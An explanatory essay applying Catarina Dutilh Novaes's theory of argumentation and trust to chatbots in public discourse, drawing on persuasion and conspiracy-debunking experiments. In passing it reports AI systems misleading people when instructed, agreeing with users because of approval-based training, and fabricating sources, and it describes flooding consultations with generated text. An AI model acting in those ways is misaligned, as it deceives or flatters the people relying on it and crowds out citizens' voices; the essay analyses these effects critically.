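# Catarina Dutilh Novaes's theory of argumentation and AI-generated text in public discourse

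## Who is Dutilh Novaes, and what has she said about ChatGPT?

Catarina Dutilh Novaes, born in São Paulo in 1976, is a Brazilian and Dutch philosopher at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam (VU). She started out as a historian of medieval logic and now works mostly on argumentation. She studies how people exchange reasons for and against claims, when that changes anyone's mind, and how trust and power affect the result. This work belongs to social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people gain knowledge from and with one another.

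Chatbots such as ChatGPT matter to this subject because they produce fluent reasons for almost any claim on demand, and because many people use them. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its "DevDay 2026 Recap" (September 2026). Dutilh Novaes is not known to have discussed ChatGPT in any essay, paper or interview, and her one reported remark about the technology behind it is a question about mathematical proof. Readers therefore have to work out what her theory implies for chatbots in public debate from her account of argument between people.

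### From medieval logic to social epistemology

Dutilh Novaes studied philosophy in Brazil and took most of her electives in mathematics. She then joined the first cohort of the Master of Logic at the University of Amsterdam, because she thought she knew too little logic to be a philosopher of logic. She picked the mathematical track and failed a course for the first time in her life, as she recalls in The Illogician's *Interview with Prof. Catarina Dutilh Novaes* (2026). For her thesis she went back to philosophy and chose medieval logic. Nobody at the institute knew anything about it, but her supervisors agreed out of curiosity. She received her doctorate, on medieval logic and semantics, from Leiden in 2006.

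Dutilh Novaes's work on medieval material already had a lot to do with conversation. Several of the early papers listed in her CV deal with *obligationes*, a form of disputation that scholars practised in medieval universities. In a common version, one player (Opponent) puts forward a sentence, often a false one, and the other (Respondent) accepts it for the sake of the game. Opponent then proposes further sentences one at a time. Respondent must concede any sentence that follows from the commitments made so far, deny any that conflicts with them, and otherwise answer according to the facts. Opponent wins by driving Respondent into a contradiction. For example, if the opening sentence is "Every man is running", then "Socrates is a man" doesn't follow from it, but Respondent concedes it because it is true. Respondent must then concede "Socrates is running", which follows from the two together,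 even if Socrates is sitting down.

In a 2009 paper she described these disputations as a regimented version of "the game of giving and asking for reasons". The phrase is associated with the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that making a claim means taking on a commitment that others can ask you to defend. So she saw logic as rooted in exchanges between people well before she turned to politics or the internet. She develops the idea most fully in *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction* (2020), which traces deductive proof to a dialogue between someone who puts forward a proof and someone who looks for gaps in it. The book won the Lakatos Award, a prize in the philosophy of science, in 2022.

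Dutilh Novaes turned to everyday argument in 2018, when she moved from Groningen to the VU and began "The Social Epistemology of Argumentation", a project with €1.7 million from the European Research Council that her CV dates to 2018–2023. *The human factor*, a text she published at the VU in 2019, has a subtitle that describes the new direction fairly well, "doing philosophy in a messy world by asking inconvenient questions". With Sullivan, Lagewaard and Alfano, she wrote a chapter on whether people change their minds on Twitter, using the Dutch dispute over Black Pete, the companion of Saint Nicholas whom performers traditionally play in blackface. She wrote another chapter with Jeroen de Ridder on whether fake news is anything new. Both chapters predate ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022.

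In this period she also began to write about power, and she has described related problems in her own career. She told The Illogician that for years she was often the only woman in the room at events on the philosophy of logic. Around 2009 she started an online list of women working in logic, because conference organisers kept defending all-male programmes by saying there were no women to invite. She added that race, class, disability and sexual orientation also affect who is excluded. Her current project takes her work on power further. Olnon (2026), in *Filosofie kan behoorlijk subversief zijn* ("Philosophy can be quite subversive"), introduces her as a fellow of the Netherlands Institute for Advanced Study who is building a conceptual framework for studying how colonialism has influenced scientific practice.

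### Argumentation, testimony and vigilance

Logicians use "argument" for a set of sentences, some of which (the premises) are supposed to support another (the conclusion). An argument in this sense can exist on a page with no one present. Argumentation is something people do: they exchange reasons for and against claims, and they can object, ask for more reasons, concede a point or leave the exchange. A chatbot can obviously produce an argument, but it is much harder to settle whether anyone who reads it is taking part in argumentation.

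Philosophers contrast argumentation with testimony, which is accepting a claim because of who says it, without further reasons. Suppose a neighbour tells you that the river will flood tonight. If you move your car because she is an engineer at the water board, you have relied on her testimony. If she shows you the gauge readings and the rainfall upstream, and you ask whether the sluices are open, the two of you are engaging in argumentation. In practice the two overlap, since you still trust that the readings are real and that she hasn't left out any that point the other way. Much of Dutilh Novaes's recent work is about this overlap.

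The definition of testimony assumes that the speaker is a person, which makes it hard to apply to machines. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, argues that the accepted theories commonly reject the possibility that a talking device can testify. If those theories are right, philosophy doesn't yet have a settled name for believing a chatbot's bare statement.

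Epistemic vigilance is the set of mental checks people use to judge whether to believe a speaker and a message. The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and colleagues introduced the idea in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010). They note that humans depend heavily on what others tell them, which exposes them to error and deceit, and argue that listeners with no defence would stop benefiting from communication. They therefore claim that humans have a suite of cognitive mechanisms that reduce this risk. Some assess whether the speaker knows the subject and whether she has a reason to mislead. Others assess the message, mainly by whether it fits with what the listener already believes. In the flood example, you would run both kinds of check without noticing.

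ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a system that learns from enormous quantities of text to predict the next word, as Boom's *ChatGPT, een nieuwe wijk in onze oude stad* explains for Dutch readers. It writes by predicting a word, adding it to the text and predicting again. Developers train the model further so that it gives useful answers to users' questions.

Her general view of argumentation builds on a comparison with trade. In the chapter *The Social Epistemology of Reasoning and Argumentation* she discusses two accounts that do not make truth the ultimate goal of reasoning. Hugo Mercier and Sperber's "interactionist" account holds that reasoning serves mainly to produce arguments that convince others and to evaluate their arguments. Michael Tomasello's account emphasises coordination. She then proposes that argumentation is a form of exchange, and borrows from social exchange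 theory, a framework in sociology and social psychology. According to that theory, people give and receive things they value, such as help, advice or esteem, and tend to carry on as long as what they get seems worth what they give up. In an argument, people exchange information, reasons and criticism. What they give up includes time and effort, and they risk being misled. She later organised such exchanges into three stages (attention, judgement of the source, engagement with the content), which she calls the three-tiered model.

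Thinking of argument as exchange also makes it easy to see how arguments can go wrong, because one party to an exchange may have far more to offer than the other, or may be unable to leave.

### The complaint in *Reason and Power in Argumentation*

Her new book, *Reason and Power in Argumentation* (2026), brings the results of the project together. Cambridge University Press' *Logic* catalogue scheduled it for November 2026, and a Swedish bookseller lists it at 280 pages, with a publication date of 30 November. According to the publisher's summary, the book criticises an overly idealised picture in much of the literature on argumentation and deliberation. Theorists assume that people have no cognitive limitations, meet in largely cooperative settings, have similar social standing and share the same goals. Dutilh Novaes wants to account for cognitive limitations, conflicts of interest and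 differences in power.

A public meeting about closing a village school illustrates what each assumption leaves out (the example is not Dutilh Novaes's own). The council has published a 200-page report, and the parents have had one evening to read it. Hardly anyone can check the figures, so people have to decide whom to believe, and a theory that assumes minds have no limits cannot explain how they do it. The official presenting the report has already promised the site to a developer, which gives him a motive to select evidence that favours closure and gives the parents a motive to doubt even his good evidence. One mother knows that the enrolment forecast is wrong but keeps quiet because she rents her house from a councillor. The meeting could reach the wrong decision even if every sentence spoken were true and every inference valid.

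A defender of the idealised theories can reply that ideals don't have to describe anything. Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher most closely associated with the idea that only the force of the better argument should count, knew that real meetings are not like that. The ideal is a standard for judging what is wrong with them, and we need some such standard to complain about the mother's silence. This seems right, but an ideal without friction still gives bad predictions about what arguments do to the people who hear them. Someone who expects the better argument to win will keep supplying better arguments, when the trouble is that nobody trusts the person who supplies them.

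The book is also no attack on reason. In the abstract of a talk she gave on 3 June 2026, UQAM's *The social epistemology of argumentation* (2026), Dutilh Novaes describes its aims in almost the same words as the publisher: to investigate the limits of what reasoned discussion can achieve and to moderate "unrestricted optimism on the power of reason", while recognising the important role of rational arguments in science, politics and education. Under the abstract she cites four of her papers:

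- "The Role of Trust in Argumentation" (2020)
- "Can Arguments Change Minds?" (2023)
- "Critical Contextual Empiricism for Busy People" (2025, with Ç. Dede), on scientific argumentation as an exchange
- "Who Gets to Play?" (2025)

### Her record on AI

Neither AI nor digital media comes up in the publisher's summary of the book, the abstract of the June talk, or the April 2026 interview in the Illogician, a magazine read by logic students in Amsterdam.

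The one reported statement dates from 16 September 2025, the second day of a workshop on the mechanisation of mathematics at the Lorentz Center in Leiden. Breman (2025), in *Workshop "Mechanization and mathematical research"*, reports that Dutilh Novaes described proofs as a dialogue and wondered whether computational devices, like diagrams, are "joint epistemic actions", for example when a mathematician is in dialogue with an LLM. In cognitive science, an epistemic action is something a person does to find things out or make thinking easier, such as turning a puzzle piece to see whether it fits. A joint epistemic action involves more than one participant, and two mathematicians sketching on the same blackboard would be a standard case.

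Afterwards she sat on a panel with the philosopher Walter Dean and the mathematicians Sophie Morel and Kevin Buzzard. They discussed whether mechanisation is changing our idea of what a proof is, and disagreed about errors that spread through journals, which some considered a problem and others fruitful. Breman does not record who took which side. The workshop also set up a committee to write a "Leiden Declaration" on AI and mathematics. Breman names Jim Portegies, Rodrigo Ochigame and Michael Harris as coordinators, but not Dutilh Novaes, so the declaration is not evidence of her opinions.

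The evidence here is limited to a question, which another participant summarized in two sentences, with no answer. She may well have said more, since she speaks often and remarks in lecture halls or on social media are less well documented than papers. Computer scientists knew of her, as her CV lists a keynote, its title still to be confirmed, for the September 2020 conference on Computational Models of Argument, a meeting for researchers who build formal and computational models of arguing. But attributing a position on ChatGPT to her, for or against, would be a guess.

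The setting of the remark also limits how widely it applies. A mathematician who works on a proof with an LLM is an expert who can check its output. She can go through the steps herself or use a proof assistant (a program that verifies formal proofs). She has a good chance of catching any nonsense, so she needn't care much what sort of thing she is talking to. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a vaccine is safe or whether the school should close is more like the parents with the 200-page report. They usually can't check the content, so a good deal depends on how they judge the source.

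## Does it matter who, or what, is giving the argument?

In *The Role of Trust in Argumentation*, Dutilh Novaes (2020) denies Hugo Mercier's claim that exchanging arguments lets messages get through "even in the absence of sufficient trust". Unlike testimony, an argument comes with support that the listener can inspect. Some theorists would therefore say that if the parents with the 200-page report don't trust the official, they can ask for his reasons and judge those. If Mercier is right, it hardly matters what a chatbot is, because readers can judge its arguments on their merits.

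### Why arguments need some trust

Dutilh Novaes's case starts from treating argument as a form of exchange. People have little time and usually several possible partners, so they choose those who seem knowledgeable and don't seem to be acting in bad faith. A buyer who suspects a car dealer of hiding a defect may reasonably assume that the dealer's arguments are flawed. Asking for more reasons won't help the buyer much, because they will come from the same dealer.

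She adds that an argument is a set of assertions. Someone who says "A, therefore B" asserts A, asserts B, and asserts that A supports B. The philosopher Katherine Hawley held that trusting an assertion means trusting the speaker both to know and to be sincere, and Dutilh Novaes extends this to arguments. Often you can't check the step from A to B yourself. It may take specialist knowledge, and even when it doesn't, people are bad at checking inferences, which is why logicians have spent millennia cataloguing fallacies. Arguing can also reduce trust. She cites simulations by Erik Olsson in which agents who trust each other but hold different views trust each other less after deliberating.

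Dutilh Novaes puts her conclusion most bleakly in the abstract of a talk with the same title, *The role of trust in argumentation*, where she calls argumentation "ineffective precisely where it is most needed". Her published claim is more careful. She accepts that politicians argue all the time with people they distrust. She thinks trust matters when someone hopes to learn from the exchange, and even then only "typically (though perhaps not always)".

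Dutilh Novaes suggests that people who already trust a speaker may still benefit from hearing the argument because it helps them understand the conclusion. If you know why a river will flood, you can work out what to do when the forecast changes, which you couldn't do from a warning alone. She leaves the details to later research.

### Attention, choice, engagement

The 2020 paper sketches the three-tiered model, and *Can arguments change minds?* (Dutilh Novaes, 2023) develops it. The first stage is attention. A source may never reach you, because of censorship or because nobody you know passes its messages on, or you may miss it among its competitors. At the second stage, you choose which of the sources you have noticed to take seriously, judging whether they are competent and whether they wish you well. When two of them conflict, trusting one often means distrusting the other. You weigh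 the argument itself only at the third stage, and you may still refuse to change your mind.

Dutilh Novaes thinks the source of an argument "may be even more decisive" than its content. The simplest reason is that even an excellent argument makes no difference to someone who never gives it a real hearing. Her diagram shows an agent with seven possible sources. Five catch the agent's attention, three of those seem worth hearing, and two get a real hearing. Vaccination is her main example. The journal that published the paper linking vaccines to autism retracted it and scientists debunked its claim, yet hesitancy remains strong, and scientific counter-arguments have done little to reduce it. People are more likely to accept a vaccine when their own doctor strongly recommends it.

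Dutilh Novaes also tells two stories of conversion. Megan Phelps-Roper grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, a Kansas congregation known for picketing funerals with homophobic signs. She presumably met more tolerant ideas at school, but they didn't change her mind. On Twitter she argued for years with people she came to like, among them a web designer in Jerusalem who knew the Bible well, and in 2012 she left the church. Derek Black, whose father founded the white supremacist site Stormfront, went to college, where most students shunned him once they learned who he was. A few Jewish students invited him to their Shabbat dinners. Some of them answered the studies he cited on race and IQ with newer and better ones, and over a year or two he dropped his claims one by one.

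Hill, in *The Relevance of Belief Outsourcing to Whether Arguments Can Change Minds*, replies that this evidence is also consistent with Phelps-Roper and Black having adopted the beliefs of people they had come to trust, without being persuaded by the arguments. Black's own account, which mentions studies and statistics, suggests that the arguments had some effect. But people are good at inventing respectable reasons for what they have done, and Dutilh Novaes concedes that nobody can be sure what caused the change. She claims only that arguments sometimes change minds, and that attention and trust are necessary for this but not sufficient.

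Her model also differs from Mercier and Sperber's in that people judge the source before they engage with the content. On their account, as she reads it, people do both at once and each influences the other, so a surprisingly good argument could raise your opinion of a stranger. Two life stories can't show which account is right. An experiment that kept the argument the same and changed only who seemed to be giving it would help, and LLMs have made such experiments easy to run.

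### One argument from a doctor, a stranger and a chatbot

Suppose Marta, who is 67, can't decide whether to get the shingles vaccine. She comes across the same argument for it three times. Shingles becomes more common with age and can leave nerve pain that lasts for months. The vaccine makes shingles much less likely, and the side effects usually pass within days, so it is worth having at her age.

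When Marta's doctor argues for a vaccine, she listens because he has treated her for fifteen years, could lose his licence, and will have to face her if something goes wrong. She might take the vaccine on his word alone. When an anonymous account posts the same sentences, she scrolls past because she has no idea whether a nurse or an advertising agency wrote them.

By asking the chatbot a question, Marta has given it her attention and more or less chosen it as a partner. The third stage may go better than at the surgery, since she can ask about her other medicines at midnight and keep asking until she understands. The basis for her choice is less clear. She has some evidence of the chatbot's competence, such as the name of the company or earlier answers that turned out well, but answers with mistakes she never noticed will also count in its favour. Evidence of goodwill is harder to find,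 because the chatbot has no licence to lose and no patient to face. The company that runs it does have a reputation, but it also has commercial interests that may not coincide with Marta's health.

### Is a chatbot the kind of thing one can trust?

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, distinguishes trust in people, who can betray us, from trust in objects, which can only disappoint us. An informant deserves the first kind of trust only if she believes what she tells us. His example is a creationist who teaches evolution well because it is her job. Her pupils can rely on her lessons, but they would feel betrayed if they learned what she believes. He thinks a chatbot isn't a candidate for this kind of trust because it doesn't understand its own sentences and so can't believe them. He notes that some researchers dispute the claim about understanding, and anyone who agrees with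 them can reject this step of the argument.

Pritchard argues that a trustworthy object must be safe, meaning that it could not easily fail, which is different from usually succeeding. A parachute may open 99% of the time and still come close to jamming at every pull. Knowledge requires safety too. You can't know from the odds that your lottery ticket has lost, but you can know it from the results in a respected newspaper. Pritchard thinks chatbots are unsafe like the parachute. They are mostly accurate, but they also make things up, including sources, which he attributes to their producing answers without regard for truth. So you can't come to know something just by trusting a chatbot's answer, even when the answer is right, but you can by checking it independently.

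The verdict seems too uniform, because how easily a chatbot could have gone wrong surely depends on the question. It could get an obscure citation wrong more easily than a standard fact about shingles. But Marta may not be able to tell which sort of question she has asked, since both answers come in the same confident prose, and that supports Pritchard's view. In any case, his argument is about whether people *should* trust chatbots, while what happens at Dutilh Novaes's second stage depends on whether they do.

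Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, suggests why they might. It takes effort for a person to be fluent, patient and helpful. A doctor who explains shingles clearly has had to study it, and one who stays to answer questions gives up time. An LLM produces the same features with almost no effort, so they no longer indicate knowledge or concern. Maynard calls them "honest non-signals" because they are real but don't mean what they would in a person. The chatbot also has no visible motive, which removes the usual trigger for suspicion. Users may even ask it whether an argument is any good, and so rely on it to evaluate the argument as well. And because developers train models on human approval, the models tend to agree with whoever is asking.

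If this is right, chatbots could pass the second stage without anyone making much of a judgement. Maynard presents the idea as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly. He expects the effect to be weaker when users have been warned, know the subject, compare sources or face a serious decision. He also speculates that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable, partly because they use chatbots more and trust themselves to notice problems.

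### Changing the label on a message

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports a July 2024 experiment with a final sample of 1,601 Americans. Each participant read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. It rose about one point less with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.89 to 0.80), although around nine in ten participants believed the label they saw. Only older participants reacted noticeably more negatively to messages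 labelled as AI-written.

This is a weak test of Dutilh Novaes's claim. Both labels included the word "expert", and the team deliberately picked topics on which few people hold firm views, so hardly anyone had a reason to distrust either source. Earlier results were mixed. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people found identical arguments significantly less persuasive with an AI label, especially when the alternative was a human expert.

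### Arguing with conspiracy believers

Conspiracy theories are a harder test, since people who believe them tend to distrust governments, the press and scientists. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that a conversation with a chatbot reduced such beliefs. The effects were 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, large for this field, and they persisted two months later.

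To find out why, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, took the procedure apart. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, rated their confidence in it, talked to the chatbot and rated it again. The first experiment had 1,290 participants, who started at about 82 out of 100. The main versions gave these results:

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
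| --- | --- |
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants think of it as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI has instructions to be brief | 13.8 |
| AI has instructions to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version differed clearly from the standard one, though the experiment could only have detected differences larger than about half the standard effect. In a second experiment, with 903 participants, most of the effect didn't require any back-and-forth. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, by 11.8 after a single tailored message and by 1.4 after a chat about something unrelated.

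The team also looked at trust, pooling three experiments with 2,594 people who had rated how far they agreed that they "generally trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT". Each extra point on that seven-point scale added about 2.1 points to the drop in belief. But the conversation still lowered belief by 10.7 points among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average.

Two other experiments varied who the debunker appeared to be, and their results differed. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an "expert". Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, with no significant difference between the two groups. In the "expert" group, 45% later described their partner in a way that showed they thought it was human,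 while 21% suspected it was an AI.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, used a similar set-up for conspiracy theories about COVID-19, with about 550 people in the analysis. They expected the AI label to work better, but belief fell by 7 points when participants knew they were talking to an AI and by 5.9 points more when they thought it was a human (d = 0.30). The supposed human was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, not a medical expert. Participants saw the "human" as more neutral, and this statistically accounted for much of the difference. The researchers left out 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, so the most suspicious participants may be missing from the "human" group, although the two groups had similar beliefs at the start.

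### Do the results count against her?

These results count against a strict reading of the model, on which a distrustful listener never considers the content of an argument. People with little trust in AI did consider the content, and many changed their minds. Mercier could fairly claim this as support.

But the experiments leave out much of what the model describes. Participants had signed up for a study and the researchers assigned them a partner, so attention and choice were largely settled in advance. At home, someone who distrusts chatbots can close the window or never open it. General distrust of new AI technology is also milder than the car buyer's suspicion that this particular speaker wants to mislead them. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment closer to that case, in which participants who had first read that the chatbot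 was politically biased rated it as less persuasive (d = −0.31 for the stronger warning).

There is also good reason to think that participants trusted the chatbot to some extent. Its persuasiveness depended on facts, which few people can check in the middle of a conversation. For example, the chatbot claimed that the flag on the moon had a horizontal rod along its top edge to hold it out. Someone who stops believing the landing was faked because of this claim has followed an argument, but has taken its premise on the chatbot's word. This is what Dutilh Novaes means when she says that arguments consist of assertions.

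False claims can benefit from the same trust. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that people are not inherently better at resisting an AI that misleads them than one that informs them. Debunking produced more large changes of mind, however, and later corrections reversed the misleading chatbot's effects. Instructing that chatbot to give only accurate information also made it far less effective. But whoever runs a chatbot decides whether to give it that instruction, and readers can't see whether it has been given.

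This looks more like the ordinary trust people give a speaker who hasn't yet made them suspicious than special deference to machines, since the AI label made no difference in one experiment and had a negative effect in the other. That trust may be shrinking. Ballot and colleagues suspect their result differs from the earlier one partly because health matters more to people, and partly because bad experiences and negative news coverage have made them warier of chatbots.

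## What does a flood of fluent text do to public argument?

The participants in those experiments had one chatbot and little else to read, but in public debate a message first has to get noticed. This is the attention stage of Dutilh Novaes's model. John Stuart Mill, the Victorian philosopher whose defence of free speech she starts from, wrote that facts and arguments can't affect a mind unless they reach it. He worried mainly about censors. Dutilh Novaes replies that removing the censor doesn't guarantee anyone a hearing. Sources still compete for readers, and arguments from marginalised groups tend to get less attention. Lewiński and Dutilh Novaes (2025), in *The Many-to-Many Model*, draw on the model's three stages in their account of online communication.

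LLMs matter at this stage because they let people produce text with very little effort, while reading it takes a person as long as ever.

### A consultation with 10,000 comments

Suppose a town asks residents about a plan to close a road, and 1,000 people write in. The official in charge has time to read 50 comments, which she picks at random. Then someone uses a chatbot to send in 9,000 more, all of them different, polite and plausible. The official still reads 50, but on average only five of those now come from people.

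The official becomes most likely to miss information that only a few residents have. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 mention that ambulances use the road to reach a nursing home, and none of the generated comments do. Without the generated comments, she has about a 65% chance of reading at least one of those 20. With them, her chance is under 10%. This happens even if the generated comments are true and she finds them all worthless, because they still take up 45 of her 50 readings.

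An official who reads a consultation for reasons rather than votes could have software group similar comments, then read one from each group. That would work if the 9,000 comments repeated a handful of points. But a chatbot can also produce hundreds of different objections, and someone then has to check which are relevant to the road. Grouping also hides how many people cared enough to spend part of an evening writing.

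Filtering creates a different problem by excluding some residents' comments. Suppose a detector removes 90% of the generated comments and, by mistake, 5% of the human ones. That leaves 900 generated comments and 950 human ones, so about half of the official's sample again comes from people. But 50 residents now have no chance of being read, and they probably don't know it. Some of the correctly removed comments may also come from residents who asked a chatbot to phrase what they really think, perhaps because they don't write the language well.

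### Old tricks and new channels

In *Is Fake News Old News?*, Dutilh Novaes and de Ridder (2021) ask how much of this problem is new. They define "fake news" as coordinated, deliberate efforts to manipulate public opinion with false, misleading or confusing messages that pose as journalism. This definition excludes conspiracy theories and stories that people make up just to earn money from clicks.

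They describe three models of manipulation. In Model A, politicians tell voters what they like to hear, such as the Brexit campaign's claim that Britain sent the EU £350 million a week, but opponents remain free to answer. In Model B, rulers combine propaganda with censorship, as in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. In Model C, the manipulator lets opponents speak but puts out so many falsehoods, half-truths and competing stories that the public can't pick out what the opponents are saying. The writer Peter Pomerantsev calls this "censorship through noise".

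If whoever sent the 9,000 comments wanted to bury the residents' views, the consultation is a small case of Model C. The chapter's pre-internet example is the tobacco industry, which funded and promoted research that made the link between smoking and lung cancer look less certain than it was. Telling people to think for themselves is a poor defence against this, because they still have to decide whom to believe, and the manipulator has already discredited reliable sources and presented unreliable ones as experts. Dutilh Novaes and de Ridder point out that the Russian state broadcaster Russia Today used the slogan "Question More".

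In "Is Fake News Old News?", Catarina Dutilh Novaes and Jeroen de Ridder argue that most of what people call new about fake news is old. Seventeenth-century English newsbooks reported invented victories and the deaths of kings who were still alive, and American newspapers around 1900 printed faked interviews. They also found no decisive evidence that fake news had more reach or influence than before, at least in the United States and Europe, though they add that Brazil and the Philippines may be different. Studies of the period around the 2016 American election suggested that a small group of heavy internet users read most of the fake news and that it had too little influence to change the result. They do consider the way fake news spreads to be new. Propagandists have adapted to social media, learned which kinds of posts ranking algorithms promote, and used troll farms (groups of people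 who post under false identities) and automated accounts to make their material rank higher.

The point about content applies to generated text too, since a generated lie about a politician is much like a printed one. The finding about reach may not, because it summarizes evidence from before ChatGPT, and the two philosophers warned that later research might contradict it. Their remarks on cost are more useful. They note that setting up a website already cost almost nothing, whereas getting a large audience to see its material regularly took a lot of time and money. So an LLM saves a propagandist with a website little. It saves a troll farm more, because people there had to write the posts and answer the replies.

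Their three models also assume a manipulator with a plan, but a flood of text can arise without one. Thousands of people can each use a chatbot for an ordinary purpose, such as writing a complaint or a job application, and together overwhelm the people who have to read it all.

They end with the worry that if some political actors use Model C, those who stick to Model A are at a disadvantage, and everyone may be pushed towards flooding. This applies to the consultation, where residents who see 9,000 generated comments in favour of closing the road have an obvious reason to generate 9,000 against it.

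### Arguing when nobody has time

In *Critical Contextual Empiricism for Busy People*, Dutilh Novaes and Dede (2025) discuss scientists, who have long dealt with too much text. Critical contextual empiricism is the philosopher Helen Longino's theory that science becomes objective when researchers with different assumptions criticise one another. She wants scientific communities to respond to criticism and to share intellectual authority among everyone qualified.

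Dutilh Novaes and Dede agree that criticism is central, but they think the theory doesn't adequately address the drawbacks of criticising. A careful critique takes time that the critic could have spent on her own research. A junior scholar who criticises a famous one may damage her own reputation, and a biologist who argues with creationists may make creationism look like a serious scientific position. They conclude that a scientific community needs ways to decide which arguments to ignore, because engaging with all of them is "neither feasible nor desirable".

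Their main example is peer review, in which researchers assess each other's papers before a journal publishes them. They cite an estimate that reviewers spent over 100 million hours on this in 2020. Reviewers usually get no pay and, because they are anonymous, no immediate credit. The system depends on authors doing their share of reviewing. By a common rule of thumb, if you submit three papers and each gets two reports, you owe six reviews. But journals are bad at catching people who submit a lot and review little.

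Dutilh Novaes and Dede don't discuss AI, but LLMs could make this worse by reducing the work of submitting a paper without reducing the work of reviewing one properly.

Dutilh Novaes and Dede also call predatory journals a natural experiment in doing without filters. These journals charge authors for publication and accept all or nearly all submissions. They add to a volume of papers that already strains scientific publishing, and they make poor work look respectable, which confuses laypeople and sometimes scientists. Dutilh Novaes and Dede take this as evidence that gatekeeping is essential. Members of the small learned societies of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries could perhaps read everything the others wrote, but once a community grows too large for that, someone has to filter the work.

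Editors pick reviewers they have heard of and trust, so prominent researchers and rich countries get more say. Online repositories, where researchers post papers before review, don't solve this, because readers there concentrate on well-known authors.

The same thing would probably happen in the town. An official who has 10,000 comments and cannot tell who wrote them will turn to senders she recognises, such as the business association or a large landlord. A resident who belongs to no organisation has even less chance of being heard than the random sample gave him. If this is right, a flood of anonymous text helps established organisations even when they had nothing to do with it. This is an inference from Dutilh Novaes and Dede's account of science, and real consultations might turn out differently.

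They propose modest remedies: better records of who reviews, training for junior scholars, a wider range of editors, and more spending by journals on managing the process. A town could likewise pay for more readers, or check that each comment comes from a resident. The check would stop one person from posing as 9,000, but it would deter residents who will only comment anonymously.

### Is the fear of AI misinformation overblown?

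Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in 2023 that demand and distribution, not supply, limit how much misinformation people take in. Dutilh Novaes disagrees with Mercier, a psychologist, about trust, but her chapter with de Ridder contains a good deal of evidence that supports his view here. If a small group reads most fake news and other people's news diets are fairly varied, a larger supply needn't reach anyone new. A site with a million generated articles still has to get them into people's feeds, which was always the hard part. Mercier also thinks people are quite good at judging what others tell them. Dutilh Novaes and de Ridder call that claim controversial and mention a friendly disagreement with him about it.

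This argument is strong for news feeds, and it fits the attention stage of the three-tiered model. But it assumes that readers choose what to read, and some can't. The official, journal editors and complaints staff have to deal with whatever comes in. Their institutions have already promised attention to people who write to them, so writers don't have to win it, and the supply of text matters a great deal.

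The point about distribution has also become weaker since 2023. Many people now take their questions to a chatbot, as Marta did, and search engines show generated answers even to people who only wanted a list of links. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, gives the example of Google's AI Overview, which in February 2025 presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. Google didn't intend to mislead anyone, so Shao treats such errors as a distinct form of misinformation that comes from the way models generate text and needs no human motive to deceive.

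The potential audience is large. Shao cites a 2025 survey in which at least 46% of Americans reported using AI tools to look for information. It is less clear how much harm the errors do. Error rates vary a lot by topic, and in one study that Shao cites, ChatGPT fabricated only 0.6% of its academic references on questions about science with a broad consensus. Shao also says that researchers still need to test how persuasive these errors are.

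The experiments on conspiracy beliefs fill part of that gap by showing that a chatbot instructed to mislead can change what people believe. But the researchers recruited the participants, so Simon, Altay and Mercier could accept every result and still doubt that many people would seek out such a chatbot on their own.

Demand may be less of a limit than it used to be, though. A propagandist with a printing press had to guess what many readers wanted to hear. A chatbot can write for one reader at a time, and people who want support for something they already believe can ask for it.

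### Does it help to recognise AI text?

A flood would do less harm if readers recognised generated text and treated it with more suspicion. Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, studied this with 99 students in Lublin, Poland. They assigned 33 students to each of three dialogues, all written by GPT-4, in which a user asks for advice about exercise and mental health. One dialogue was accurate, one contained moderate pseudoscience (exercise "detoxifies the brain"), and one contained pure invention, such as the claim that electromagnetic fields from muscles realign neural pathways.

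The students rated the accurate dialogue 5.30 out of 7 for credibility, the moderately pseudoscientific one 3.73 and the invented one 3.36. So they noticed that something was wrong with the last two, but the difference between those two ratings could easily be due to chance. Students who scored higher on intellectual humility, meaning awareness that their own views on health might be wrong, gave the pseudoscience lower ratings. Humility made no visible difference to ratings of the accurate dialogue. The researchers call this pattern suggestive because the groups were small.

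After rating the dialogue, the students said who they thought had produced it. About 62% recognised that AI was involved, 28% thought two humans were talking, and the rest weren't sure. Recognising AI had no visible connection with credibility ratings. Students who recognised it gave an average of 4.11, and those who thought both speakers were human gave 4.18 (p = .959 across all three groups).

Rządeczka and colleagues infer that teaching people to detect AI may protect them less than teaching them to judge content. The result fits the labelling experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, but it is weak evidence by itself. Researchers can't randomly assign students to notice AI, so those who spotted it may have differed from the others. Students also spotted the AI more often in the accurate dialogue (70%) than in the moderate pseudoscience (48%). This should have slightly raised the average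 rating among those who spotted it, which could hide a small penalty for AI text. With 99 participants, the study would probably have missed such a penalty even without this problem.

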